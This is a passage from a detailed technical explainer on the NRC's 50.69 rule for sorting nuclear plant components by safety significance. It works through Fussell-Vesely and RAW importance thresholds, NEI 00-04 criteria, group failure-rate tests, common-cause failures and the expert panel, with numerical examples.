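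Most industry commenters thought the same text was too prescriptive. Some believed that general industrial practice would be enough, or that a plant did not need to consider how lighter treatment affected reliability once it had tested higher failure rates in the risk model. The NRC found that these readings differed significantly from its intent. It pointed out that industrial practices varied widely, so a plant could not satisfy the rule just by citing them.

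The Advisory Committee criticized the sorting more than the treatment. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, was writing a sorting guideline called NEI 00-04. In March 2002 the committee objected that the guideline did not directly assess how materials degrade. An early version also multiplied failure rates by five to test the effect of lighter treatment, and the committee found the justification for that number weak.

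Committee member Peter Ford raised degradation again at the subcommittee meeting in February 2004. He worried that a plant might stop inspecting a RISC-3 part and learn of a crack only when the part lay in two pieces on the floor. Anthony Pietrangelo of NEI replied that Ford was wrong to assume plants would do nothing for RISC-3 equipment. Doug True, an industry consultant, added that a separate ASME procedure dealt with aging in pipes and other passive parts. Pietrangelo was right, because the rule does require inspection. But how well a plant would catch a slow crack depends on which inspections it chooses.

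In the final rule the NRC removed the more prescriptive RISC-3 requirements, as the industry had wanted, and put a general performance requirement in their place. It also made some additions that responded to critics:

- Treatment must be consistent with the assumptions behind the sorting.
- Plants must find the causes of significant problems and prevent them from recurring. NEI itself had proposed wording for this.
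- Fracture toughness requirements stay in force.
- Periodic reviews must include the plant's own operating experience.

The NRC refused to review treatment plans in advance. Instead, it planned to inspect a sample of the plants that adopted the rule. Inspectors would look mainly at how the plants sorted their components and at the more important equipment, and would also check RISC-3 treatment for common-cause problems.

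This compromise left much of the detail outside the rule. The requirement to test RISC-3 components is a single sentence, and it does not mention exercising valves. The NRC explained why exercising is insufficient only in the notice published with the rule. An owner who reads the sentence alone could conclude that exercising is sufficient, as commenters had before the NRC corrected them.

The dispute arose because there was no agreed measure of how much special treatment improves reliability. Some commenters wanted owners to estimate and bound the effect of reducing that treatment. The NRC accepted that reliability might fall and that the size of the change was hard to predict. It therefore required plants to assume a higher failure rate, show that the added risk would be small, and then monitor their test results for signs that the real rate was approaching the assumed one.

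Such results accumulate slowly. Suppose a plant has 100 similar valves, tests each once a year, and expects 1 failure in 1,000 tests. It will see about one failure in ten years. If lighter treatment made the valves fail five times as often, the plant would see about one failure every two years, and could need several years to tell this from bad luck. Pooling data from many plants would help, but a sudden common-cause failure could still come before any trend was visible.

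NEI also argued that plants should not need a license amendment. The NRC had first planned to let plants proceed without prior approval if they followed a detailed appendix of sorting criteria. Industry commenters objected that rigid criteria would discourage better methods and lead to more exemption requests. The NRC said that without such criteria, its reviewers would have to use their own judgment on each application, which required an amendment. The rule therefore left the sorting criteria flexible but required NRC review.

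### Predicted costs and benefits

The main figures in the NRC's analysis came from the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of plants with reactors of that make:

| | One-reactor site | Two-reactor site |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sorting 12 systems and running the program, over three years | $2.4 million | $3.3 million |
| Saving per year | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Time to recover the cost | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
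| Net present value if the plant runs to 2040 | $11.2 million | $23.4 million |

Much of the cost of sorting components is specialists' time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated from trials that three people would need about two weeks to prepare the information on an average system, and that they and a five-member panel would then spend three days discussing it. That is about 54 person-days per system, or about 650 for twelve systems. The agency expected plants to become faster with practice.

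If all 48 Westinghouse plants adopted the rule, the total saving could exceed $500 million. But the NRC expected only four applications, one a year, and planned 400 hours of staff time to review each. By the owners' figures, four plants running to 2040 would save $45 million to $94 million in total, depending on how many reactors they had.

These estimates were rough. The NRC had asked for cost data in 2000 and received none, and comments on the 2003 proposal added nothing to the owners' figures. The NRC described its own analysis as largely qualitative and put no dollar value on gains or losses in safety. It thought that greater attention to RISC-2 equipment might make plants safer, and that the limits on added risk would contain any harm from lighter treatment of RISC-3 equipment. Because the rule was voluntary, the NRC did not try to prove that any particular plant would gain. It needed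 only a reasonable expectation that the benefits would exceed the costs, and it left each owner to decide whether the savings justified the work.

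## How the two importance thresholds sort components

To sort components, plants calculate each one's FV and RAW and compare them with fixed limits. Ideally, they would calculate how much the frequency of accidents would rise if each component got lighter treatment, but nobody can do this reliably because the effect of special treatment on failure rates is unknown. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) wrote in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that decisions are best based on CDF and LERF themselves, but it accepted that this was difficult for special treatment.

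### The two formulas

A cut set's frequency is the product of its parts, so total risk rises in a straight line with the failure probability of any one component. If that probability is p, the total risk R is:

R = ap + b

Here b is the combined frequency of the cut sets that do not include the component, and ap is the combined frequency of those that do. Dividing out p leaves a, which is how often per year everything else in those cut sets goes wrong, so that the component's failure would complete the accident. R can be either CDF or LERF. The two importance measures are then:

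FV = ap / R

RAW = (a + b) / R

The top line of RAW is the total risk with p set to 1, meaning that the component is certain to fail. It equals R + a(1 − p), and a equals FV × R / p, so:

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − p) / p

An analyst who knows p can therefore calculate either measure from the other. In the earlier example, pump A's separate failure has a probability of 0.01 and appears in one-eleventh of the risk. Its RAW is 1 + 0.091 × 99, or about 10, which matches the tenfold increase in that example.

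### The three limits

These formulas describe a single basic event, but a component usually has several, because it can fail in several ways. NEI's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), the final version of NEI 00-04, combines them into three criteria. A component becomes a candidate for high safety significance if it meets any one of these:

- The FVs of all its basic events, including common-cause failures, add up to more than 0.005.
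- The highest RAW among its individual basic events is above 2.
- The highest RAW among the common-cause events that include it is above 20.

The guideline illustrates this with valve A, one of three similar valves:

| Basic event | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Valve A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| Valve A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
| Valve A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
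| Common cause keeps A, B and C from opening | 0.004 | 54 |
| Common cause keeps A and B from opening | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
| Common cause keeps A and C from opening | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

No single event for valve A has an FV above 0.005, but together they reach 0.0108. The highest individual RAW is 1.7, below the limit of 2, but the common-cause RAW is 54, above the limit of 20. Valve A is therefore a candidate, and either the total FV or the common-cause RAW would have been enough to make it one. Valves B and C also become candidates because the common-cause event includes them. The analysts record that failure to open accounts for most of valve A's importance, so that the plant knows which function to protect.

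Analysts do the same for LERF. A valve that closes off a pipe through the containment wall may have almost no effect on CDF, but if it is involved in 1 percent of large early releases, it is a candidate to be classified as safety-significant.

A component can also matter because its failure starts an accident, but some PRA software leaves this effect out of the importance measures. When it does, NEI adds a separate check. The component is a candidate if it can directly cause an event, such as the loss of all feedwater, that shuts down the reactor and impairs a key safety function, and if that event has an FV above 0.005.

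### A pump and two valves

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year. Three of its components have these values, leaving common-cause failures aside:

| Component | Failure probability | Yearly frequency of its cut sets | FV | RAW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.01 | 0.0000006 | 0.06 | 6.9 | Candidate for high |
| Injection valve | 0.001 | 0.00000002 | 0.002 | 3.0 | Candidate for high |
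| Bypass valve | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 1.1 | Candidate for low |

The pump's FV is 0.0000006 / 0.00001 = 0.06, and its RAW is 1 + 0.06 × 99, or about 6.9, so it exceeds both limits.

The injection valve is involved in only 0.2 percent of core damage accidents, which is under the FV limit, partly because it is so reliable. If it were certain to fail, such accidents would be three times as frequent, so its RAW alone makes it a candidate. The bypass valve fails ten times as often as the injection valve but contributes half as much risk, because the plant copes fairly well without it. Losing it altogether would raise CDF by only 10 percent.

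The two measures also change differently when a component becomes less reliable. If the injection valve's failure probability rose from 0.001 to 0.01, its FV would rise almost tenfold, to about 0.02, but its RAW would fall only from 3.0 to 2.9. RAW depends mainly on the rest of the plant, while FV depends heavily on the valve's current reliability, which special treatment may have helped to produce. A plant that used only FV might relax the treatment of a valve because it rarely fails, and the valve could then fail more often.

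### Where the two limits meet

A component exactly at both limits has an FV of 0.005 and a RAW of 2. Putting these into the formula gives 1 = 0.005 × (1 − p) / p, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. Components with a lower failure probability than this reach the RAW limit first, and those with a higher one reach the FV limit first.

| Failure probability | FV at which the component reaches a limit | RAW at that point | Limit reached first |
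|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.05 | FV |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.5 | FV |
| 1/201 | 0.005 | 2 | Both |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | RAW |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2 | RAW |

For a single basic event, one of the two limits is always redundant. The RAW limit doesn't affect how a pump that fails once in 100 demands is sorted, because any such pump with a RAW above 2 already has an FV above 0.01, which exceeds the FV limit of 0.005. For a valve that fails once in 10,000 demands, the RAW limit has the same effect as lowering the FV limit fiftyfold.

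Because FV cannot exceed 1, RAW cannot exceed 1 + (1 − p) / p, which simplifies to 1/p. The startup feedpump in the earlier example fails once in 50 demands and appears in every cut set, so its RAW is exactly 50. A component that fails half the time could not have a RAW above 2, however much depended on it, so only its FV could make it a candidate. No basic event with a probability above 1 in 100 could reach South Texas's highest RAW category, which was 100 or more.

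### Where the numbers came from

The definition of RAW comes from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report Battelle Columbus Laboratories prepared for the NRC. Industry guidance also cites the report for "risk reduction worth", the factor by which risk would fall if a component never failed. Risk reduction worth equals R/b, or 1 / (1 − FV), so an FV of 0.005 corresponds to a risk reduction worth of 1.005.

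Both main thresholds appear in NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guideline for the maintenance rule. The 2015 edition, NEI's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, treats a component as probably risk-significant if its risk reduction worth is above 1.005 or if its failure would at least double core damage frequency (CDF). A third test covers components in the cut sets that make up the top 90 percent of CDF. A plant that uses these methods gives the lists from all three tests to a panel of specialists, who decide which components are significant.

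The FV limit also appeared in the *PSA Applications Guide*, which Doug True and colleagues wrote for EPRI in 1995. The guide suggested an FV of 0.005 for a component and 0.05 for a whole system, according to the 2002 edition of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. True later helped NEI write the sorting guideline for 50.69.

Plants combined FV and RAW in different ways. The ACRS letter of 2000 describes applications in which a component ranked high if its FV was above 0.1, its RAW was above 100, or it had both an FV above 0.005 and a RAW above 2. The injection valve in the example would not have ranked high under those rules, because its FV is only 0.002. NEI 00-04 is stricter because exceeding either the FV limit of 0.005 or the RAW limit of 2 is enough.

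NEI justifies its limits for FV and individual RAW only by precedent, calling them "previously accepted values for similar applications", and does not derive them from an acceptable level of risk. It sets a higher limit of 20 for common-cause RAW because these events disable two or more parallel sets of equipment. It considers 20 conservative but gives no calculation to support it. The NRC endorsed the guideline for trial use in May 2006, with the option of revising its position after the first applications.

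### The same parts in safer and riskier plants

Specialists were already debating the importance measures when the NRC began work on the rule. *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) examined several problems that might limit the measures' usefulness. Vesely published "supplemental viewpoints" on the paper in the same journal, and Cheok and colleagues replied with a one-page *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998). In September 1999, Michael Cheok was one of the NRC staff working on the rule.

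One difficulty is that both measures are relative to the plant's own total risk. If two plants have different totals, a component can add exactly the same risk at each and still fall into different classes. The table puts the pump and two valves from the example into three plants, keeping a and p the same:

| Component | CDF of 1 in 1,000,000 | CDF of 1 in 100,000 | CDF of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
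| Pump | FV 0.6, RAW 60: high | FV 0.06, RAW 6.9: high | FV 0.006, RAW 1.6: high |
| Injection valve | FV 0.02, RAW 21: high | FV 0.002, RAW 3.0: high | FV 0.0002, RAW 1.2: low |
| Bypass valve | FV 0.01, RAW 1.99: high | FV 0.001, RAW 1.1: low | FV 0.0001, RAW 1.01: low |

The safest plant has to keep special treatment on all three components. The riskiest plant can relax it on both valves, although their failures add just as much risk there. Making a plant safer can therefore leave it with more components above the thresholds.

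Cheok and colleagues concluded that fixed limits made little sense if the aim was to control the actual increase in risk. ACRS quoted them on this point for both FV and RAW in *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman.

Under the formula R = ap + b, if lighter treatment multiplies a component's failure probability by k, total risk rises by the fraction (k − 1) × FV. If k is 5 and the component is just under the FV limit, CDF rises by 4 × 0.005, or 2 percent. At a plant with a CDF of 1 in 10,000, five such components in separate cut sets would raise CDF by 1 in 100,000, the largest increase the NRC counts as small. At a plant with a CDF of 1 in 100,000, it would take 50 components to reach that limit. At a plant with a CDF of 1 in 1,000,000, no number of them would reach it, because CDF would rise by only 4 in 1,000,000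 even if every cut set became five times as frequent.

RAW has no such direct link to the change in risk, because it is calculated as if the component always fails, and lighter treatment is unlikely to make a valve fail every time. If the injection valve failed five times as often, the example plant's CDF would rise by less than 1 percent. The RAW limit makes most sense as a precaution when nobody knows how far reliability might fall.

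The NRC also said in Regulatory Guide 1.174, in 2002 and again in the 2011 edition, that the limits should depend on a plant's CDF and LERF "rather than being fixed for all plants". A plant was supposed to show how its limits related to the acceptable increase in risk. NEI 00-04 nevertheless uses the same limits for every plant.

Fixed limits have a reasonable defense. At a safe plant, they err toward keeping special treatment, which costs money but does not make the plant less safe. At a riskier plant, they are more lenient, but the owner must separately show that the combined increase in risk stays within the NRC's absolute limits. Protection there depends much more on that test than on the importance limits.

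### Ratios and differences

George Apostolakis, who chaired the ACRS subcommittee on risk assessment, raised another problem at the *Meeting of the Joint Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1999). He imagined a plant with only one possible accident. In the version ACRS used in its letter a few weeks later, the initiating event happens once in 100 years, and a single protection system fails on 1 demand in 100. CDF is therefore 1 in 10,000 per year, and the system has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100.

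If the plant adds a second, independent protection system that also fails on 1 demand in 100, CDF falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The original system should now matter much less, but its FV is still 1 and its RAW is still 100. Apostolakis had read that Duke Power allowed no failures between refueling outages for components with a RAW of 100 or more. He said a plant with such a policy could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on backup systems and still have to meet the same requirement.

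Mary Drouin of the NRC staff replied that analysts should look at the difference in risk as well as the ratio. In this example, losing the original system adds 0.0099 core damage accidents per year if it has no backup, but only 0.000099 if it has one. Apostolakis agreed that this would solve the problem, but objected that the NRC's guides sorted components into categories without considering the difference.

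His example is extreme, as he partly acknowledged, because the system appears in every cut set. This puts its RAW at the ceiling of 1/p, and adding backups cannot change it. Real plants have other accident sequences. If these contributed another 1 in 100,000 per year, adding the second protection system would reduce the original system's FV from 0.91 to 0.09 and its RAW from 91 to 10. The measures therefore respond to better backup in a realistic plant, though a RAW of 10 is still five times the limit.

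### Errors in the rest of the model

Since R is in the denominator of both measures, a mistake about one kind of accident affects the ranking of unrelated components. The 1999 ACRS letter illustrated this by adding earthquakes that cause core damage once in 1,000 years to its example of a plant with a single protection system. The protection system's FV fell from 1 to 0.09 and its RAW from 100 to 10, although the system itself had not changed. ACRS was concerned because analysts often used cruder and more pessimistic methods for earthquakes and fires than for equipment failures. Overestimating fire risk, even out of caution, makes other components look less important.

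NEI 00-04 deals with part of this problem by assessing different hazards separately, so that a high earthquake estimate does not affect the ranking for accidents that begin with equipment failures. It also covers cases where a pessimistic estimate of flooding inside the plant dominates the result. If such an estimate raises the example plant's CDF from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, the injection valve's RAW falls from 3.0 to 1.4, and the valve drops below both limits. Analysts must therefore calculate the measures twice, with and without the flooding, and a component that exceeds a limit either time is a candidate.

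Very reliable components can drop out of the calculation because, to keep the model manageable, software discards cut sets below a chosen frequency. For a plant with a CDF of 1 in 100,000, NEI recommends a cut-off of 1 in 10 billion or lower. Suppose a tank fails with a probability of 1 in a million, and its failure would multiply CDF by six. All its cut sets together have a frequency of only 1 in 20 billion, so the software discards them and the tank's RAW appears to be 1. Analysts can avoid this by rerunning the whole model with the tank failed, instead of relying on a stored list of cut sets. NEI tells plants to check for such omissions.

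ACRS also questioned whether plants calculated RAW correctly for hundreds of components, because setting one failure probability to 1 may not be enough. In the earlier example, pumps A and B each fail separately on 1 demand in 100 and fail together on 1 in 1,000. If pump A is out for routine maintenance, pump B is as reliable as usual, and the accident is 10 times as frequent as normal. But if pump A has failed on demand, there is about a 1 in 11 chance that the cause has also disabled pump B. This raises pump B's overall chance of failure to about 1 in 10 and makes the accident about 91 times as frequent as normal.

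NEI's separate limit for common-cause events is meant to cover this. In this small model, the event that disables both pumps has a RAW of about 909, far above the limit of 20. The result depends on analysts having included the event in the model. If a component has no common-cause event, NEI tells them to consider whether the model needs one.

Failure probabilities are also uncertain, but plants usually calculate FV and RAW from average values. A more rigorous method would calculate the ratios for many possible values and then average the results. ACRS thought the shortcut was usually reasonable unless the uncertainties were very large. NEI cites an EPRI analysis that found the measures adequate despite this uncertainty when analysts also tested the main assumptions.

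### Why individual rankings do not describe a group

FV and RAW measure the importance of one component at a time, but 50.69 lets a plant change the treatment of thousands of them together. Cheok and colleagues found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group.

Suppose two valves of different designs are in different systems, and the plant needs only one of them to work. Each fails on 1 demand in 100, and the cut set that contains both accounts for 0.3 percent of CDF. Each valve then has an FV of 0.003 and a RAW of 1.3, so each is a candidate for low significance. But if both valves failed, CDF would be 31 times as high. If lighter treatment tripled the failure probability of one valve, CDF would rise by 0.6 percent. If it tripled both, the cut set would become nine times as frequent, and CDF would rise by 2.4 percent, which is double the sum of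 the separate effects.

If the valves were identical and in the same system, the model would normally include a common-cause event for them, and NEI's limit of 20 would apply. Models generally do not include such events for unlike components in different systems, even though a plant might buy both from the same supplier or have the same crew maintain them. Adding up the FVs does not help either, because both valves are in the same cut set, so the sum of 0.006 is twice the pair's real share of the risk.

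The NRC acknowledged in Regulatory Guide 1.174 that there was no widely accepted measure of group importance. At the subcommittee meeting recorded in ACRS's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2002), True conceded that individual measures were "not useful" for a batch of components. NEI had therefore added a test that raises the failure rates of all the low-ranked components at once. Committee member Thomas Kress suggested treating the group more like a common-cause failure and calculating its RAW on that basis.

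In *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases*, Youngblood considered a different approach, Top Event Prevention Analysis. It chooses which equipment to protect by using success paths, which are combinations of components that are enough to prevent an accident. In the example with emergency pumps A and B and the startup feedpump, any one of the three can supply the water. An owner who wanted two separate ways to supply it could keep high standards for pump A and the startup feedpump and relax them for pump B. Even if pump B became much less reliable, both protected pumps would have to fail before the water supply was lost.

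Some plants were using this method by 2000, and ACRS thought it might have advantages for defense in depth. It avoids the group problem because it selects a whole set of components that can do the job together. But the owner has to decide how many success paths to protect, and there may be several equally good sets. Pumps A and B are identical, for example, so choosing between them would be arbitrary, and they would get different treatment despite having the same FV and RAW.

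## From the risk model's ranking to the final class

A component that stays under the FV and RAW limits is only a candidate for low safety significance. Under NEI 00-04, plant staff next consider its role in fires, earthquakes and shutdowns, vary the model's assumptions, and check what else could prevent an accident if it failed. They also raise the failure rates of all the low-ranked components at once and recalculate the plant's risk. The expert panel then decides the component's final class. In Regulatory Guide 1.201, which endorsed the procedure, the NRC said a plant must follow all the steps because they depend on one another.

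Most of the steps can only raise a component's class. The panel can reverse some findings of high significance but not others:

| Reason for ranking a component high | Can the panel still rank it low? |
|---|---|
| It exceeds an FV or RAW limit in the PRA for accidents that start inside the plant at full power | No |
| A simpler method for fire, earthquakes, other external hazards or shutdown relies on it | No |
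| It fails the defense-in-depth check | No |
| It exceeds a limit in a PRA for fire, earthquakes, other external hazards or shutdown | Yes, if its average importance across all hazards is low |
| It exceeds a limit only when analysts vary an assumption | Yes |

### Fires, earthquakes and shutdowns

The required PRA covers "internal events", mainly accidents that begin with equipment failures or operator errors inside the plant. For other kinds of risk, a plant can use a PRA or a simpler method:

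| Source of risk | Simpler method | What ranks high under the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fire-induced vulnerability evaluation, which screens out unimportant fires | Anything that helps in a fire that analysts could not screen out, or that they needed in order to screen one out |
| Earthquake | Seismic margin analysis, which checks whether chosen equipment could shut the reactor down safely | All of the chosen equipment |
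| High winds, external floods and similar hazards | Screening of each hazard | Anything needed to protect against the hazard |
| Shutdown | Safety plan for periods when the reactor is off | The main system and first backup for each key safety function, and anything whose failure could start an accident |

If the plant has a PRA for one of these hazards, analysts apply the usual FV and RAW limits to that hazard's risk alone. If the hazard's CDF is less than 1 percent of the CDF from internal events, they can treat every component as having low safety significance for that hazard.

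The simpler methods do not calculate accident frequencies, so they cannot show that a component hardly matters. NEI gives the example of a barrier that protects equipment from objects thrown by a tornado. A PRA might rank the barrier low because tornadoes are rare at the site or because the equipment behind it is unimportant, but the screening method ranks it high.

A plant without these PRAs gets less relief, because the NRC does not allow lighter treatment for any component that a simpler method relies on. A plant can develop a PRA later, but its license specifies which methods it may use, so switching from a seismic margin analysis to a seismic PRA requires another amendment. In 2006 the NRC had not yet endorsed any standards for fire, external-hazard or shutdown PRAs, and each applicant had to justify its own.

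Even a full seismic PRA can leave out components that are too sturdy for an earthquake to damage. These components can rank low, but the plant must preserve the strength that justified leaving them out. This condition matters because 50.69 ends the prescribed earthquake tests for low-ranked components.

When a component ranks high only in one of these additional PRAs, analysts calculate its average importance, weighting each hazard by its CDF:

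Average FV = sum of (FV × CDF) for each hazard / total CDF

Take the bypass valve from the earlier example, which fails once in 100 demands and has an FV of 0.001 for internal events with a CDF of 1 in 100,000. Suppose its FV for fire is 0.02, four times the limit. The result depends on how much risk fire contributes:

| CDF from fire | Average FV | Average RAW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0027 | 1.3 | The panel may rank it low |
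| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0105 | 2.04 | High |

The average can never exceed the highest value for a single hazard, so this step can only help to lower a component's class. It cannot lower a high ranking from internal events, because that ranking is already final.

### Varying the assumptions

Analysts also rerun each PRA with different assumptions to see whether any low-ranked component exceeds a limit:

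- They raise all human error probabilities to the 95th percentile (a value they think the true figure has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding), and then lower them to the 5th.
- They do the same for common-cause failures.
- They assume that no equipment is ever out of service for maintenance.
- For fire, they assume that nobody puts the fire out by hand.
- For earthquakes, they assume that shaking affects all the components in an area alike.
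- They test any other doubtful assumptions that came up in reviews of the PRA.

Suppose a valve has a motor, but operators can also open it by hand. If the model assumes that operators almost always succeed, the motor looks unimportant. Raising the human error probabilities shows how much the motor matters. Lowering them is useful when operator errors dominate the total risk and make every component's share of it look small.

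When a component exceeds a limit in one of these runs, the panel receives the result with an explanation and decides what to do. The component does not automatically rank high.

In *Proposed Rulemaking and Associated Guidance for Risk-Informing the Special Treatment Requirements* (2002), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards criticized a draft of the guideline for relying on such runs. It wanted plants to carry the uncertainty in every failure rate through the whole model where possible, and said modern software made this fairly routine. The final guideline still uses separate runs, which are good at revealing one mistaken assumption but can miss the combined effect of several.

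### What is left without the component

If a safety-related component still ranks low, analysts check whether the plant could cope with each relevant design-basis event without it. They also remove any identical low-ranked components in the same system. The more often the event is likely to happen, the more backup the plant needs:

| How often the event is expected | Example | Minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
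| More than once in 10 years | Reactor shuts down abruptly | Three different trains, or two systems that each have redundant trains |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of power from the grid | One train and one system with redundant trains |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related direct-current power supply | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large coolant pipe break | One automatic system with redundant trains |

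NEI uses the low-pressure core spray pumps of a boiling water reactor as an example. These pumps add water after a large pipe break. Without them, another automatic system with at least two trains can still supply the water, so the plant has enough backup for the break. The reactor also has enough other water sources for the more frequent events. The pumps can therefore stay in the low safety-significance category.

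Analysts can take backup systems into account even when those systems' own components rank low, so two systems could each rank low because the other is available. NEI partly addresses this by requiring plants to recheck earlier decisions as they sort more systems.

A second part of the check covers the containment. A component ranks high if it does any of these things:

- It could start an accident in which reactor coolant escapes through a connected system outside the containment, or it does much to limit such an accident.
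- It isolates a steam generator after one of its tubes breaks.
- It helps to close a pipe more than 2 inches across that opens directly into the containment, or a pipe more than 3/8 inch across that is part of the reactor coolant boundary. Valves that are locked closed or that operators can only work on the spot are exempt.
- It supports the igniters that burn off hydrogen in certain types of containment.
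- It supports the only means of keeping the containment intact in the long term after core damage, if CDF and LERF do not cover that function.

The last criterion addresses the earlier concern about late containment failure, so a valve can rank high even if it contributes almost nothing to CDF or LERF.

### Components that rank high by association

Analysts then use the component rankings to rank functions. If a pump ranks high because it injects water into the reactor, "inject water" becomes a high-significance function, and every component that supports it initially ranks high too. At a February 2004 subcommittee meeting, Doug True said that this step lets plants deal with parts the PRA leaves out (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, 2004). This step also tends to put more components in the high group.

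A plant can accept this result or look for parts whose failure would not stop the function. For example, a small drain line may divert too little water to matter, and a valve locked open has no credible way of blocking the flow. Each part the plant moves to low this way must go through the group test and the panel. The extra review takes time, so NEI leaves each plant to decide whether the savings justify it.

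### Raising all the failure rates together

The group test estimates the combined effect of lighter treatment. Analysts multiply the failure probabilities of all low-ranked components in the PRA, including their common-cause failure probabilities, by the same factor, such as 3 to 5. They then recalculate CDF and LERF for the system they are sorting and for all the systems sorted so far.

The increase must stay within the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which for CDF are 10 additional accidents per million reactor-years, or 1 per million if the plant's present CDF is above 100 per million. If the increase is too large, NEI suggests lowering the FV limit, for example from 0.005 to 0.0025, which moves some components back to high.

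Suppose a plant wants to relax the treatment of 40 valves, each involved in 0.01 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. If no two valves share a cut set, together they are involved in 0.4 accidents per million reactor-years. Tripling their failure probabilities raises this by 0.8, to 1.2.

Now suppose the valves are in 20 pairs, and both valves in a pair must fail for the accident to happen. Each valve is still involved in 0.01 accidents per million reactor-years, but there are now only 20 cut sets, so the total is 0.2. Tripling both valves' failure probabilities makes each cut set nine times as frequent, which raises the total to 1.8. That increase of 1.6 is twice the increase in the previous case, although the starting total was half as large.

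| Factor | Added accidents per million reactor-years, separate cut sets | Added accidents per million reactor-years, shared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 19.8 |

At a plant with a CDF above 100 per million, where the limit is 1, the pairs fail the test at a factor of 3. The separate valves pass at 3 but fail at 5, so their result depends on which factor is chosen from NEI's range. At a safer plant, where the limit is 10, both groups pass at 3 and 5, but the pairs fail at 10.

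The test covers only components in the PRA, as True confirmed at the 2004 meeting. This leaves a large gap, since South Texas had PRA importance measures for only about 6 percent of the components in its safety systems. For components outside the PRA, a plant has to rely on its ranking of functions, its defense-in-depth check and its panel.

### The evidence for the factor

The factor is supposed to cover any loss of reliability from lighter treatment. In its notice for the final rule in the Federal Register (2004), the NRC said the test is based on the presumption that the assumed increase in failure rates "bounds any reasonable estimate" of the real one. But nobody had measured the real increase.

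The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called one draft's justification weak. That draft suggested factors from 2 to 5, although South Texas had used 10.

Under the final guideline, the chosen factor must not push the plant's risk over the limits, and the plant's monitoring must be able to detect a change of that size. Neither criterion shows how much less reliable a valve becomes with less testing or a cheaper replacement part. The first also makes the test partly circular, because a plant could choose a factor low enough to pass.

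NEI's main argument is that the low-ranked components are extremely unlikely to all deteriorate together. It expects that a plant would notice the increase in failures and act long before that happened. The argument is reasonable for parts that wear out gradually and independently and whose faults show up in routine tests. For those parts, tripling every failure rate at once would probably overstate the risk. The argument is less convincing for a part that works normally in a cool room but would fail in hot steam, because routine tests would not reveal the fault.

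Monitoring is also slow for reliable components. NEI tells plants to group similar parts and investigate when failures exceed twice the expected number, so that they can act before the increase reaches the factor assumed in the group test. The 100 valves in the earlier example, with about one expected failure in ten years, have about 0.3 expected failures in three years, so a single failure exceeds the trigger. If the failure rate hasn't changed, there is about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in that time. If the rate has tripled, there is about a 41 percent chance of seeing none.

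The NRC similarly warned that waiting for the number of failures to double may not be practical for components with low failure rates. It did not replace the trigger with a different number, but it suggested in the Federal Register notice that plants might use different factors for different groups of components, depending on how much lighter treatment was likely to harm each group. That would make more engineering sense than one factor for everything, but the plant would need to know more about each group.

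### Failures with a shared cause

Lighter treatment could also create new common-cause failures. A plant might buy the same cheap part for several systems, or stop an inspection that used to catch the same fault in all of them. The group test raises the probability only of common-cause failures already in the PRA, so it misses any that analysts left out.

NEI says that PRAs normally leave out common causes of failure that affect different systems, because differences in design and operating conditions make them negligible. But elsewhere in the guideline, NEI warns that plants could buy low-ranked parts with reduced controls and use them in multiple systems, and it tells plants to watch for such failures.

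In Regulatory Guide 1.201, the NRC told plants not to rely on the first argument as a basis for treatment, and said that the group test cannot show the effect of an increase in common-cause failures across systems or in known forms of degradation. Plants must instead find and correct such problems through testing, feedback and corrective action. They must also look for failures that have the same cause but happen at different times, which NEI's definition of common-cause failure had left out.

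The 20 pairs of valves show how much the test could miss. Suppose each valve fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and everything else needed for the accident happens once in 100 years. Each pair then contributes 0.01 accidents per million reactor-years, as before. Now suppose the plant starts using a cheaper grease in all the valves, and the grease disables both valves in a pair on 1 demand in 10,000.

This one cause adds 1 accident per million reactor-years for each pair, or 20 for all the pairs. That is double the higher of the two limits and more than twelve times the increase analysts found by tripling the failure rates. Yet each valve's failure rate has risen by only about 10 percent, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, so a plant watching for failures to double would not notice the change.

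The example assumes the worst case, in which the grease affects every pair. Many real problems would appear in one valve first, and the plant would have time to fix the others. The NRC was most concerned about mechanisms that develop too fast for the plant to respond, or that stay hidden until an accident.

Plants can also prevent the problem directly. The NRC allows them to identify and keep the parts of the old treatment that protect against known degradation and common causes. For the valves, a plant might keep its controls on grease and drop other paperwork. This seems more reliable than waiting for failures, but it only works for causes that engineers already understand.

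### The expert panel

The panel needs at least five designated members, with expertise in plant operation, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and PRA. According to the Federal Register, at least three members should have worked at the plant for five years, and at least one should have spent three years modeling and updating its PRA.

For a safety-related component that has ranked low so far, the panel considers whether its failure could do any of the following:

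- directly start a type of accident that analysts left out of the PRA because it was too rare
- cause a reactor coolant leak too large for the normal supply to make up
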